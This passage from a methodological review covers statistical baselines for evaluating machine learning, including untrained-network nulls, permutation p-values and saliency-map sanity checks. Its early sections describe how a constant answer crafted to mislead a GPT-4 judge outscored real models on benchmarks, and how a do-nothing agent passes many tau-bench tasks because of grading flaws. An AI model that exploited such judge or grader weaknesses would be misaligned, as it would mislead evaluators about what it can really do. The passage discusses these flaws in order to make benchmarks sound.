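For 100 yes-or-no questions, this gives the same figures as picking the best of several useless rules, about 58% after ten attempts. With 1,000 questions, raising the floor to 58% takes more than 10,000 attempts.

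Yauney and Mimno applied this floor to six language models with about 7 billion weights each, which they had heavily compressed to make the tests harder. The models answered questions from 16 tasks, with one, two or four worked examples in the prompt, and the researchers kept the best result from up to 200 choices of examples. Of the 288 best results, 255 beat ordinary guessing, but 56 of those (22%) did not beat the best of the same number of guessers. The floor is probably a little too high, because it assumes independent attempts, while two prompts given to the same model tend to produce many of the same answers. It applies only to the questions used to choose the prompt, so ordinary guessing is again the right comparison if researchers test the winning prompt once on new questions.

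Open-ended questions have no fixed options to guess from, so many benchmarks use a language model to judge the answers. The floor for these benchmarks is a system that gives the same answer to every question. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested such systems on three popular benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge. One constant answer, designed to mislead the judge, won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after an adjustment for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. Similar constant answers scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, also above the best verified models.

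Constant responses containing only self-praise had win rates below 1% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A developer who had tried only those would have concluded that the benchmark was sound. The floor therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for a high-scoring constant, much as a flexible metric's score depends on the size of its search. Zheng and colleagues called for benchmarks to add protections against cheating. Their figures apply to the 2024 judge and grading templates, so a benchmark that has changed either one needs a new test.

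### Agents that do nothing

For agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the natural baseline is an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested one on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% reported for an agent based on GPT-4o. It also passed 6% of the retail tasks. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. The benchmark counted these as solved if the database was unchanged at the end, which is always true if the agent does nothing.

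Zhu and colleagues found a similar flaw in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, whose judge accepted empty replies on tasks with no valid answer. Their checklist for benchmark developers includes reporting suitable baseline comparisons alongside results.

A floor this high makes the scores of real agents hard to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores between 10% and 54% for 14 models on 50 airline tasks, with GPT-5 at 30%. Several models scored below the do-nothing floor, which is possible because an agent that attempts an impossible task may change the database and fail. The top score corresponds to 27 tasks. Doing nothing passes 19 of the 50, so the top agent solved between 8 and 27 of the other 31, depending on how many of those 19 it passed.

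The benchmark's makers have since revised it, but the flaw remains in the airline tasks. *τ²-Bench* (2025) introduced separate checks on the agent's actions and on what it tells the customer, which could catch an idle agent. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the airline tasks in the March 2026 release still use only the database check and a check for required outputs. The *𝜏³-Bench* announcement from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, describes corrections to expected actions and tighter grading in the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

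Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, audited 146 airline and banking tasks in November 2026. In 24 of the airline tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, and 23 of those also don't require the agent's messages to include any particular information. An agent that does nothing therefore gets full marks on 23 of the benchmark's roughly 50 airline tasks, or about 46%. This floor is even higher than the one Zhu and colleagues found in the original version.

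Correcting the answer key does not necessarily lower the floor. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks that excludes those with wrong answers, unclear instructions or dates in the past. It does not list being passable by doing nothing as a reason for exclusion. A direct fix would be to require something an idle agent cannot produce, such as telling the customer why the ticket can't be changed.

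Other agent benchmarks do better on this test. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing failed all 72 tasks they could run from Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, which test work at a computer's command line. For a more demanding comparison, they took a correct solution and left out one step or changed one value slightly. On 33 of the airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, the grading rejected an idle agent but accepted at least one of these faulty solutions. On average, it rejected only 53% of the faulty solutions.

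## Measuring the gap between trained and untrained scores

Suppose again that a metric with a scale from 0 to 1 gives a trained network 0.48. Researchers run the metric on 20 untrained copies of the network, each with its own random weights. The untrained scores average 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.04 and a maximum of 0.31. The table shows four ways to measure the gap, where B is the number of untrained networks.

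| Measure | Formula | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | trained score − untrained mean | 0.26 | How much untrained scores vary |
| Share of the available range | raw difference / (maximum possible score − untrained mean) | 0.26 / 0.78 = 0.33 | How much untrained scores vary |
| Difference in standard deviations | raw difference / standard deviation of the untrained scores | 0.26 / 0.04 = 6.5 | Whether the gap is large enough to matter |
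| Monte Carlo p-value | (1 + number of untrained scores at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1) | 1 / 21 = 0.048 | How far the trained score lies above the others |

### The size of the gap

The raw difference is the easiest measure to read because it is in the metric's own units, but it ignores how much room there was for improvement. The share of the available range accounts for this. In the example, training closed a third of the distance between the untrained mean and a perfect score.

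The difference between trained and untrained scores and the share of the available range it covers can disagree sharply when scores are close to the ceiling. Rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and from 0.22 to 0.26 are both differences of 0.04, but the first covers 80% of the available range and the second about 5%. The share is also less reliable near the ceiling, because it divides by a small number. If a trained network scores 0.97 and the true untrained mean is between 0.94 and 0.96, the share could be anything from 25% to 50%. The real ceiling may also be below 1. If 3% of the test labels are wrong, a network that always gives the right answer scores about 0.97, and the formula should use that as the maximum. When untrained networks score this high, harder test examples usually help more than a different formula.

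*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses a stricter version of the share. It sets the zero point at a high score that the null rarely exceeds, rather than at the null's mean, and counts anything below that as zero. The paper's metrics compare the activations of two networks, and its null comes from shuffling the data, but the same calculation works with untrained networks. At the 5% level with 20 untrained networks, the zero point is the highest untrained score if the trained network beats them all. In the example, the share falls from 0.33 to (0.48 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or about 0.25.

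Measuring the gap in standard deviations of the untrained scores shows whether it is large compared with the differences between random draws. But a handful of untrained networks gives only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If untrained scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate with three scores, and about 0.8 to 1.5 times with 20. With three untrained networks, a gap of 6.5 estimated standard deviations could be only about one true standard deviation.

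### Why the Monte Carlo p-value works for any number of draws

The p-value needs no estimate of the standard deviation and no bell curve. It starts from the null hypothesis that training made no difference to the metric, so that the trained network's score is just one more draw from the distribution that produced the untrained scores. If researchers sort all B + 1 scores, the trained one is then equally likely to land in any of the B + 1 positions. The number of untrained scores above it is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to B, and each of these counts has a probability of 1/(B + 1). The probability of a count of b or lower is therefore

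p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

This is the formula in the table. The argument works for three draws as well as for a thousand, and ties can only make the p-value larger, which keeps the test conservative. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) derive the same result differently, by treating b as a binomial count whose unknown success probability is uniform under the null hypothesis and averaging over that probability.

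The number of draws, B, limits how small the p-value can get. A trained network that beats every untrained one gets a p-value of 1/(B + 1), however large its lead. That is 0.25 for 3 draws, 0.048 for 20 and 0.0099 for 100. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this test and uses 100 draws for its own probes on BERT and Pythia.

The p-value should be (b + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of untrained networks and b is the number that did at least as well as the trained one. Without the added ones, the p-value is zero whenever the trained network comes first. With three untrained networks, that happens a quarter of the time by luck alone. The error does the most damage when researchers run many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, none of which has any effect, with 1,000 random shuffles for each. About 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no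 correction for multiple tests can remove them.

A researcher who tests 30,000 latents of a sparse autoencoder one by one faces the same problem. The correct formula avoids the false zeros, but a standard Bonferroni correction would require about 600,000 untrained networks, because it divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It is more practical to compare the best-scoring latent in the trained network with the best-scoring latent in each untrained one.

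Drawing more untrained networks does not always make it easier to detect a real gap. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves this for tests based on random shuffles, and the arithmetic is the same for random networks. Suppose a trained network would outscore 98% of all possible untrained ones. With 19 draws, it has to beat every one to reach p ≤ 0.05, and it has a 68% chance of doing so. With 38 draws, it still has to beat every one, and its chance falls to 46%. With 39 draws, one untrained network may score higher, and the chance rises to 82%. Cha and colleagues advise choosing the number of draws, B, so that (B + 1) times the significance threshold is a whole number. For a threshold of 0.05, that means a number such as 19, 39, 59 or 99, so 19 would be slightly better than 20.

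The formula counts only untrained scores at or above the trained one, so it tests only whether the trained score is higher. Researchers who would also have reported a lower score as a finding need a two-sided test. A simple way to get one is to double the p-value, and reaching 0.05 then requires at least 39 draws.

### A fixed margin with three initialisations

Mechanistic Validity's *How to Report a Baseline* calls for 100 random vectors but only three untrained networks, with the mean and standard deviation of each group. Its pass rule is the fixed margin of 0.10 in criterion M3. A rank test with only three untrained networks cannot give a p-value below 0.25, so the rule's reliability depends on whether 0.10 is large compared with the variation between untrained networks.

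Suppose that training did nothing and that untrained scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The difference between the trained score and the mean of three untrained scores then has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/3), or about 1.15σ. This gives the probability that a network that learned nothing clears the untrained baseline by 0.10:

| Standard deviation of untrained scores | Chance of clearing the margin by luck |
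|---|---|
| 0.02 | less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 4% |
| 0.10 | 19% |

The margin is therefore very safe for a stable metric and unsafe for a variable one. The criterion also requires a lead over random vectors, which may lower these rates. But the rule rejects some real gaps. A lead of 0.06 fails even if untrained scores vary by only 0.01, and even a perfect score fails if the untrained mean is 0.95.

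The standard deviation that Mechanistic Validity calls for can help here if untrained scores follow a bell curve. A t-test can then compare one trained score with three untrained ones. For a one-sided p-value below 0.05, the trained score has to exceed the untrained mean by at least 3.4 times the estimated standard deviation, so a lead of 0.10 is enough only if that estimate is below about 0.03. In the running example, three untrained scores with a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.04 would give a p-value of about 0.015, well below 0.25, the lowest the rank-based test can give. However, three scores are far too few to show whether the bell curve is a reasonable assumption.

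### When untrained scores depend on the seed

That assumption can fail badly for a recent topological metric. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) studies small networks that sort points in a plane into its four quadrants. The method gradually silences one or more neurons by changing the input and checks which other neurons change their activation. It records each neuron and each group of linked neurons as a simplex, a basic building block in topology. A larger number of simplices does not necessarily mean that the network has learned a more complex computation.

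Bleher compared the trained networks with three untrained ones for each of two architectures, one with three neurons in its first layer and one with four. The table shows three of the eight comparisons, with Monte Carlo p-values calculated from the counts.

| Architecture and inputs | Trained | Untrained, by seed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four first-layer neurons, quadrant 2 | 220 | 370, 419, 8 | 0.75 |
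| Three first-layer neurons, quadrant 1 | 365 | 15, 10, 11 | 0.25 |
| Three first-layer neurons, quadrant 2 | 346 | 327, 10, 11 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the result depends on the seed. The count of 8 is the network's eight hidden neurons, with no links between them. A researcher who had tried only the seed that gave this count would have concluded that training made the structure 27 times larger, while one who had tried only either of the other seeds would have concluded that training shrank it.

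The three untrained counts in the second row are all around 10, but this is weak evidence that untrained networks always stay that low. The third row uses the same three networks with different inputs, and one network's count rises from 15 to 327. The second row is therefore weaker evidence of learning than it appears, even though the trained count is more than 130 estimated standard deviations above the untrained mean and a t-test would give a p-value below 1 in 20,000.

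For the architecture with four first-layer neurons, five of the twelve untrained counts were higher than the trained count for the same quadrant. For the other architecture, all twelve were lower, but they came from only three networks, so they are not independent. Bleher concludes that the size of the structure does not show that the network learned it. Expressing the gap as a share of the available range would not have helped, because the count has no natural maximum.

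A gap can also be almost certainly real but too small to matter. Suppose a trained network scores 0.24, while 100 untrained ones average 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and none reaches 0.24. The p-value is 0.0099 and the trained score is four standard deviations above the untrained average, so training almost certainly changed the score. But the change covers less than 3% of the available range. Running more untrained networks could lower the p-value, but it would not make the gap larger.

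### Repeating every choice for the untrained networks

The ranking argument depends on researchers treating the trained network exactly like the untrained ones. They break this condition if they search for the best result on the trained network and compare it with an ordinary result from each untrained one.

Suppose an untrained network has 12 layers whose scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 12 scores is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.53. If the best layer of a trained network scores 0.54, it is two standard deviations above the untrained mean, and a single untrained layer would do as well only 2.3% of the time. But the best of 12 untrained layers would reach 0.54 with probability 1 − (1 − 0.023)¹², or about 24%. Yauney and Mimno use the same formula to calculate how often the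 best of several random guessers would match the best of several prompts.

The inflation grows slowly with the size of the search. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum of M null scores exceeds their mean by at most a constant times σ√(ln M), where σ describes their spread. Studies comparing two networks often search over all pairs of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and the best of 144 independent scores in the example would average about 0.55. Deeper networks can therefore look more similar just because there are more pairs to choose from.

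One remedy is to compute the same maximum over layers for every null draw. For the comparison with untrained networks, this means finding the best layer of each untrained network separately, even if it is a different layer each time. Neighbouring layers usually have similar scores, so choosing the best layer inflates the result less than the formula for independent scores suggests. The untrained networks' maxima already reflect this, because their neighbouring layers usually have similar scores too.

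Choosing the layer on one set of examples and scoring it on another removes the advantage that comes from luck with particular examples. But one untrained layer may preserve more of the relevant information than another, and it will then score better on new examples too. The untrained networks therefore still need their own search for the best layer.

The same applies to a probe's settings, the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and the number of times researchers restart a fit. If they report the best of five fits for the trained network, they should report the best of five for each untrained one. But the data should normally stay the same. Bleher chose the inputs for each quadrant using the trained network's outputs, and used the same inputs for the untrained networks, whose outputs had no meaningful classes to choose from.

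Some choices can't be repeated this way. If researchers try several metrics and keep the one with the widest gap, they have already used the untrained networks' scores to choose it. The simplest solution is to test the chosen metric on a new task or a newly trained model.

### Plotting the gap against flexibility

The result can also depend on how flexible the metric's fitted part is. Suppose a linear alignment map gives 0.48 for the trained network and 0.22 for the untrained one, a small non-linear map gives 0.85 and 0.60, and a large non-linear map gives 0.99 and 0.97. The raw difference falls from 0.26 to 0.25 to 0.02, while the share of the available range rises from 0.33 to 0.63 to 0.67. Someone who saw only the shares might think the large map separated the networks most clearly, although its scores for the two are nearly equal.

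Plotting both scores against flexibility avoids this problem. At low flexibility, the fitted part may be too simple to find what the network has learned, so both scores are low, while at high flexibility it may be able to fit almost anything, so both are high. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same trade-off for explanations in general, which need enough capacity to fit the network but not so much that many incompatible explanations fit equally well. A gap that persists over a wide range of flexibility is more convincing than one that appears at a single setting.

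Picking the point with the widest gap is again a search, and researchers can correct for it by treating each network in turn as the trained one. They subtract the average curve of all the other networks from each network's curve and record the largest lead at any level of flexibility. They then rank the trained network's largest lead among those of the untrained networks and compute a p-value with the same formula.

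### Comparing several trained runs

A single trained network can support a claim about that network but not about what training usually does, because two runs that differ only in their seeds may get quite different scores. Researchers can instead train several networks and compare their scores with those of untrained networks using an exact permutation test. They pool all the scores and go through every way of dividing them into two groups of the original sizes. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

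*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) distinguishes a permutation test, which rearranges the scores researchers already have, from a Monte Carlo test, which draws new, independent cases from the null distribution. The logic is similar, though, because if training makes no difference, every assignment of the "trained" and "untrained" labels to the scores is equally likely. One trained network and B untrained ones have B + 1 possible assignments, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), as in a Monte Carlo test. A second trained network lowers that minimum considerably. Two trained and five untrained networks have 21 possible assignments, as many as one trained network and 20 untrained ones.

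Lee and March used this test on their space-weather detector and found that the untrained versions had higher average precision than the trained ones (0.337 against 0.306). The standard deviation was 0.029 among the 11 trained networks and 0.005 among the four untrained ones. Ten of the 11 trained networks scored below the untrained mean.

The trained mean is about six standard deviations below the untrained mean, but that standard deviation comes from the untrained scores alone and ignores the much larger variation among the trained networks. There are 1,365 ways to split the 15 scores into groups of four and 11, and the permutation test gave p = 0.054, which Lee and March call marginal. When they kept only the eight trained networks from a single batch of runs, the p-value fell to 0.008. They do not consider this conclusive, because it depends on leaving out three runs.

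Only the best trained network, at 0.365, scored above the untrained mean. Lee and March released this network and disclose that they selected it after seeing test results. If they had compared only this network with the untrained ones, it would have scored more than five standard deviations of the untrained scores above their mean, and the conclusion would have been the opposite. Its score is also uncertain because the test period is limited. Resampling the test data by calendar month gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.306 to 0.419, which includes the untrained mean. Recalculating the difference between trained and untrained scores in each resample would be a better check of the gap, since an unusual month may affect both.

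The trained networks began to outscore the untrained ones after Lee and March weakened the connections past each network's compressed middle. They searched for the amount of weakening separately for each network, trained or untrained. This raised the trained scores by 0.070 on average and the untrained scores by 0.0001. All 11 trained networks then scored above the untrained mean (p = 0.004). Running the search on the untrained networks too rules out the possibility that any network would have gained from it, but it doesn't rule out bias from designing the change after seeing test results.

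A metric can also give a very low p-value when the comparison is unfair. With the original connections, the trained networks detected about 20% of catalogued events and the untrained ones about 10%. Every trained network did better than every untrained one, which gave the lowest possible p-value for 1,365 assignments, about 0.0007. But the trained networks raised 2.6 times as many alarms, and a detector that raises more alarms will catch more events by chance.

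Lee and March compared three trained and four untrained networks by the number of events they matched per alarm. The trained networks matched 14% more of the sudden changes in the Earth's magnetic field that ground stations record, but 30% fewer of the shocks in the solar wind. Both differences had a p-value of 0.029, the lowest possible because there are only 35 ways to split seven networks into groups of three and four. Lee and March withdrew the result for shocks because it reversed when they adjusted for the total time under alarm instead of the number of alarms.

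## Saliency maps: do explanations change when the weights are randomised?

For an image classifier, a saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. To test a saliency method, researchers compute the map twice for the same picture, once with the trained weights and once with random ones, and measure how similar the two maps are. The method fails if they look the same, because the map then reveals little about what the network has learned.

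### Gradients and edges

A classifier computes a score S for each possible class and picks the class with the highest one. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of one of these scores, meaning its derivative with respect to every pixel:

map(x)ᵢ = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

If the derivative of the score with respect to pixel i is large, a slight change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Software finds all the derivatives in one pass by working backwards from the score and multiplying by each layer's weights. Many networks contain ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero. In the backward pass, the derivative passes through ReLU units that were active and stops at those that output zero.

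Plain gradient maps tend to look grainy, and researchers have developed many variants that give cleaner pictures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) warned against choosing among them by eye. They compared several methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, and found that its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. The outline of a bird seems a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", even if it has nothing to do with how the network reached that answer.

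Edges can appear in a map even when the weights are random, and Adebayo and colleagues use a small network to show why. It applies one 3×3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLU units and adds them up. Each pixel away from the border feeds into nine units, and its derivative is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active ones. In an evenly lit region, all nine units receive the same input, so they are all active or all at zero, and every pixel has the same derivative. At an edge, some of the nine are active and others are not, so the derivative changes and the edge appears in the map. The filter's values affect how bright the edge looks, but almost any filter will show it. Adebayo and colleagues suggest something similar may happen in deeper networks.

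### Randomising the layers

Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they started at the output and randomised one block after another until the whole network was random, comparing the map with the original at each step. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others trained, to see which layers a map depended on.

The largest network was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Randomising it completely took 17 steps. The others were a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

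They used three kinds of similarity measure. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by value and correlates the ranks. They computed it on both signed and absolute pixel values; absolute values treat evidence for and against a class alike. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two maps in small windows. The third measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. To check how the measures score unrelated maps, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and every measure was within 0.002 of zero.

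| Method | How it makes the map | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score for each pixel | Pass |
| GradCAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's activations, weighted by their average gradients | Pass |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a reference image (usually black) and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the images | Mixed |
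| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but drops negative values at every ReLU unit on the way back | Fail |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Fail |

The guided backpropagation maps barely changed at any stage, even when no trained weights were left. Adebayo and colleagues also tried the method on a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, and the maps from the trained network and a completely random one were practically indistinguishable. They cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues suggesting that guided backpropagation recovers part of the input image, which would explain why the weights matter so little.

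The mixed results depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. For integrated gradients and gradient × input on Inception v3, the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The correlation of absolute values and the SSIM stayed high, and the bird in the test picture was still recognisable in the maps after several blocks had been randomised.

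Multiplying the gradients by the input is enough to make the absolute values of two saliency maps correlate strongly. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white, the rest are black with a value of zero, and the gradients of the trained and random networks are unrelated. Every black pixel gets zero in both maps, so ranking by absolute value puts the white pixels above the black ones in both, and the rank correlation is about 0.98. If the signs are kept, white pixels are as likely to rank at the bottom as at the top, and the expected correlation is zero.

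Even some clear passes depend on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues count GradCAM as passing, but by SSIM its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

The other test by Adebayo and colleagues changes what the network learns. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Such a network has memorised its training set but does no better than guessing on new images. They compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

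The comparison network here has been trained, unlike a randomly initialised one, so the test specifically concerns the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map stays the same after this change, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses. The test also takes much more compute, since it requires training the network again.

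Gradient maps changed substantially, as did SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. GradCAM's maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Integrated gradients and gradient × input again kept the shape of the digit, though many signs changed. An analyst who saw only the pictures could have mistaken them for explanations of a working classifier.

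### Tasks where the whole object is the right answer

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a map may stay the same after the weights are randomised because it was right for both the trained and the randomised network. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may highlight it too. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object in the centre.

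They describe the task as a confounder, a factor that influences both sides of a comparison. It determines what the trained network learns and also which images researchers use to test the maps. To correct for this, they average over the tasks t that an image x could have come from:

effect of training = Σ P(t | x) · [map(x; network trained on t) − map(x; random network)]

The original test used only ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which a correct map should look different from the whole object. In one, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In this task, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks when the digits were intact.

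In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each image of a digit. They trained one network to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. They also placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the photograph that belonged to a chosen group of categories, which it did with about 77% accuracy. Its maps highlighted the relevant photograph. The maps for a random network and for a pretrained network without this extra training highlighted both.

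These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, so the 2018 finding does not hold for every task. The evidence is example pictures without similarity scores, so it is hard to judge how large or consistent the effect is. The 2018 finding still matters for ordinary tasks, because a doctor who gets the same map from a working bone-age network and a random one cannot use the map to check the network. The choice of task also doesn't explain why plain gradients changed on the same images but guided backpropagation did not.

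### What survives when the top layers are random

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. In an occlusion test, researchers cover the regions that a map ranks highest and measure how far the network's confidence falls. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each earlier layer in turn. Weight randomisation tests ranked the methods in largely the opposite order.

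One reason a map may change little is that randomising from the output down leaves the lower layers trained. If those layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no later layer can, whatever its weights, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and randomised the rest five times. LRP maps still highlighted a golf ball and the outline of a fish, and still showed a lake and the grass as irrelevant.

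Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as strong, and both groups feed into a unit with random weights centred on zero. When the strong group pushes the unit up, a theorem in the paper implies that the weak group pushes it up by at least as much only about 3% of the time. If there are 100 times as many weak activations as strong ones, this rises to 25%. The bright spots in the last trained layer will therefore often dominate the map, even though all the weights above them are random.

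Residual networks preserve even more, because their skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals and the map barely changed. The part of the map that came through the randomised layer changed, but it was small compared with the part that came through the skip connection.

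This is a good reason not to penalise a method for producing similar maps halfway through the cascade, but it does not explain the X-ray result or the last step on Inception v3, where no trained layers remained. Guided backpropagation's failure there needs another explanation, such as the simplicity of the task or the method's tendency to copy the input.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the order in which layers are randomised matters. They randomised two ImageNet classifiers layer by layer, once from the output down and once from the input up. In both orders, accuracy fell to chance after the first layer was randomised. The maps changed faster from the input up, including those of guided backpropagation and one type of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected in the original output-first order. The differences between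 methods shrank, although their ranking changed only a little. Randomising all layers at once avoids the question of order.

### When noise looks like sensitivity

The similarity measure can also make a method look better than it is. For two windows A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, SSIM is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

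where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Binder and colleagues prove that, if the means are fixed and the covariance cannot be negative, the expected size of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. A method that produced fresh random noise each time would therefore get an excellent score while explaining nothing.

Partial noise has a similar effect. Suppose randomising the weights leaves the underlying map unchanged, but each version of the map includes independent noise with three times the variance of the underlying map. The first factor is then 1 and the second is about 2 / (4 + 4), so SSIM falls to 0.25 and the method appears to react strongly to the weights, even though only the noise has changed.

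Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues argue that this helps gradient-based saliency maps pass the randomisation test. The noise comes from the weights, so the maps do depend on them, but this dependence may not help anyone understand a prediction. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether the weights affect the maps at all, not to rank methods.

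To reduce the noise, Hedström and colleagues averaged the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing them, a procedure they call Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test). The similarity scores of guided backpropagation hardly changed, but those of plain gradients and SmoothGrad rose markedly, so these two methods looked less sensitive to the weights. The largest difference between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise removed by averaging accounts for only about a tenth of that difference.

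### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

Hedström and colleagues' other revision, Efficient MPRT, does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

A map's complexity is the entropy of its values after they are sorted into 100 bins, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The entropy is zero if all the pixels fall into one bin and highest if they are spread evenly. The score is the relative rise in entropy after the weights are randomised, so a rise from 2 to 3 gives 0.5. The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map should contain less structure.

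This changed the rankings considerably. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient methods, the opposite of the 2018 result, and no method was best on every combination of network and dataset. In some settings, LRP, GradCAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below maps made of random numbers. However, the new measure ignores location, because the bins record only how often each value occurs. If the bright pixels moved from the bird to the sky and their values stayed the same, the score would be zero.

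Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests were. A reliable test should give stable results after a tiny disturbance to the images or the network, and different results after a severe one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 combinations of networks, datasets and saliency methods. Both revised versions scored higher than the original in 12 of the 16 combinations, often by a small margin, and neither scored above 0.74.

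The maps from all ten saliency methods tested changed at least somewhat when the weights were random, so in that sense every method passes, including guided backpropagation. This criterion is easy to meet, and the 2018 calibration against noise shows only what complete dissimilarity looks like. Comparing the maps of two separately trained networks would provide a second reference point. If a trained network's map resembles a random network's map as closely as it resembles another trained network's map, the small changes that count as a pass have little to do with learning.

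### The test in current use

The 2018 results still shape how researchers describe these methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) includes a table of published passes and failures, which lists guided backpropagation as failing both tests and plain gradients and SmoothGrad as passing both. GradCAM and its relatives have a partial result for weight randomisation. LIME, SHAP and RISE, which estimate importance from a model's outputs on altered inputs, have no entries because Sarpong and Commey found no evidence to report.

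The table simplifies some results. It lists integrated gradients and gradient × input as passing without qualification, although Adebayo and colleagues found that the result depended on the signs. It also lists deconvnet, a method related to guided backpropagation, as failing and cites Adebayo and colleagues, who mention a theoretical result about it but report no test of it. The table draws on only two papers and omits the later results on tasks, layer order and noise. Sarpong and Commey do warn that outcomes depend on the implementation, architecture and dataset.

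Their ten-item reporting checklist is more useful than the pass marks. Item 8 calls for the result of at least one of the two randomisation tests, and item 9 adds a measure of faithfulness, such as an occlusion test, and a measure of stability. Item 2 requires researchers to state whether a map uses signed or absolute values, a choice that decides the test result for integrated gradients. However, the checklist's example for that method reports only a "pass under cascading randomization". It doesn't state whether the values were signed or which similarity measure was used, so a reader could not tell which of the two 2018 results it matches.

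Researchers have also extended the tests to other networks, including object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original top-down version to an image transformer and treats low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This conclusion is too strong, because low similarity shows only that the map depends on the weights, and noise can also produce low similarity.

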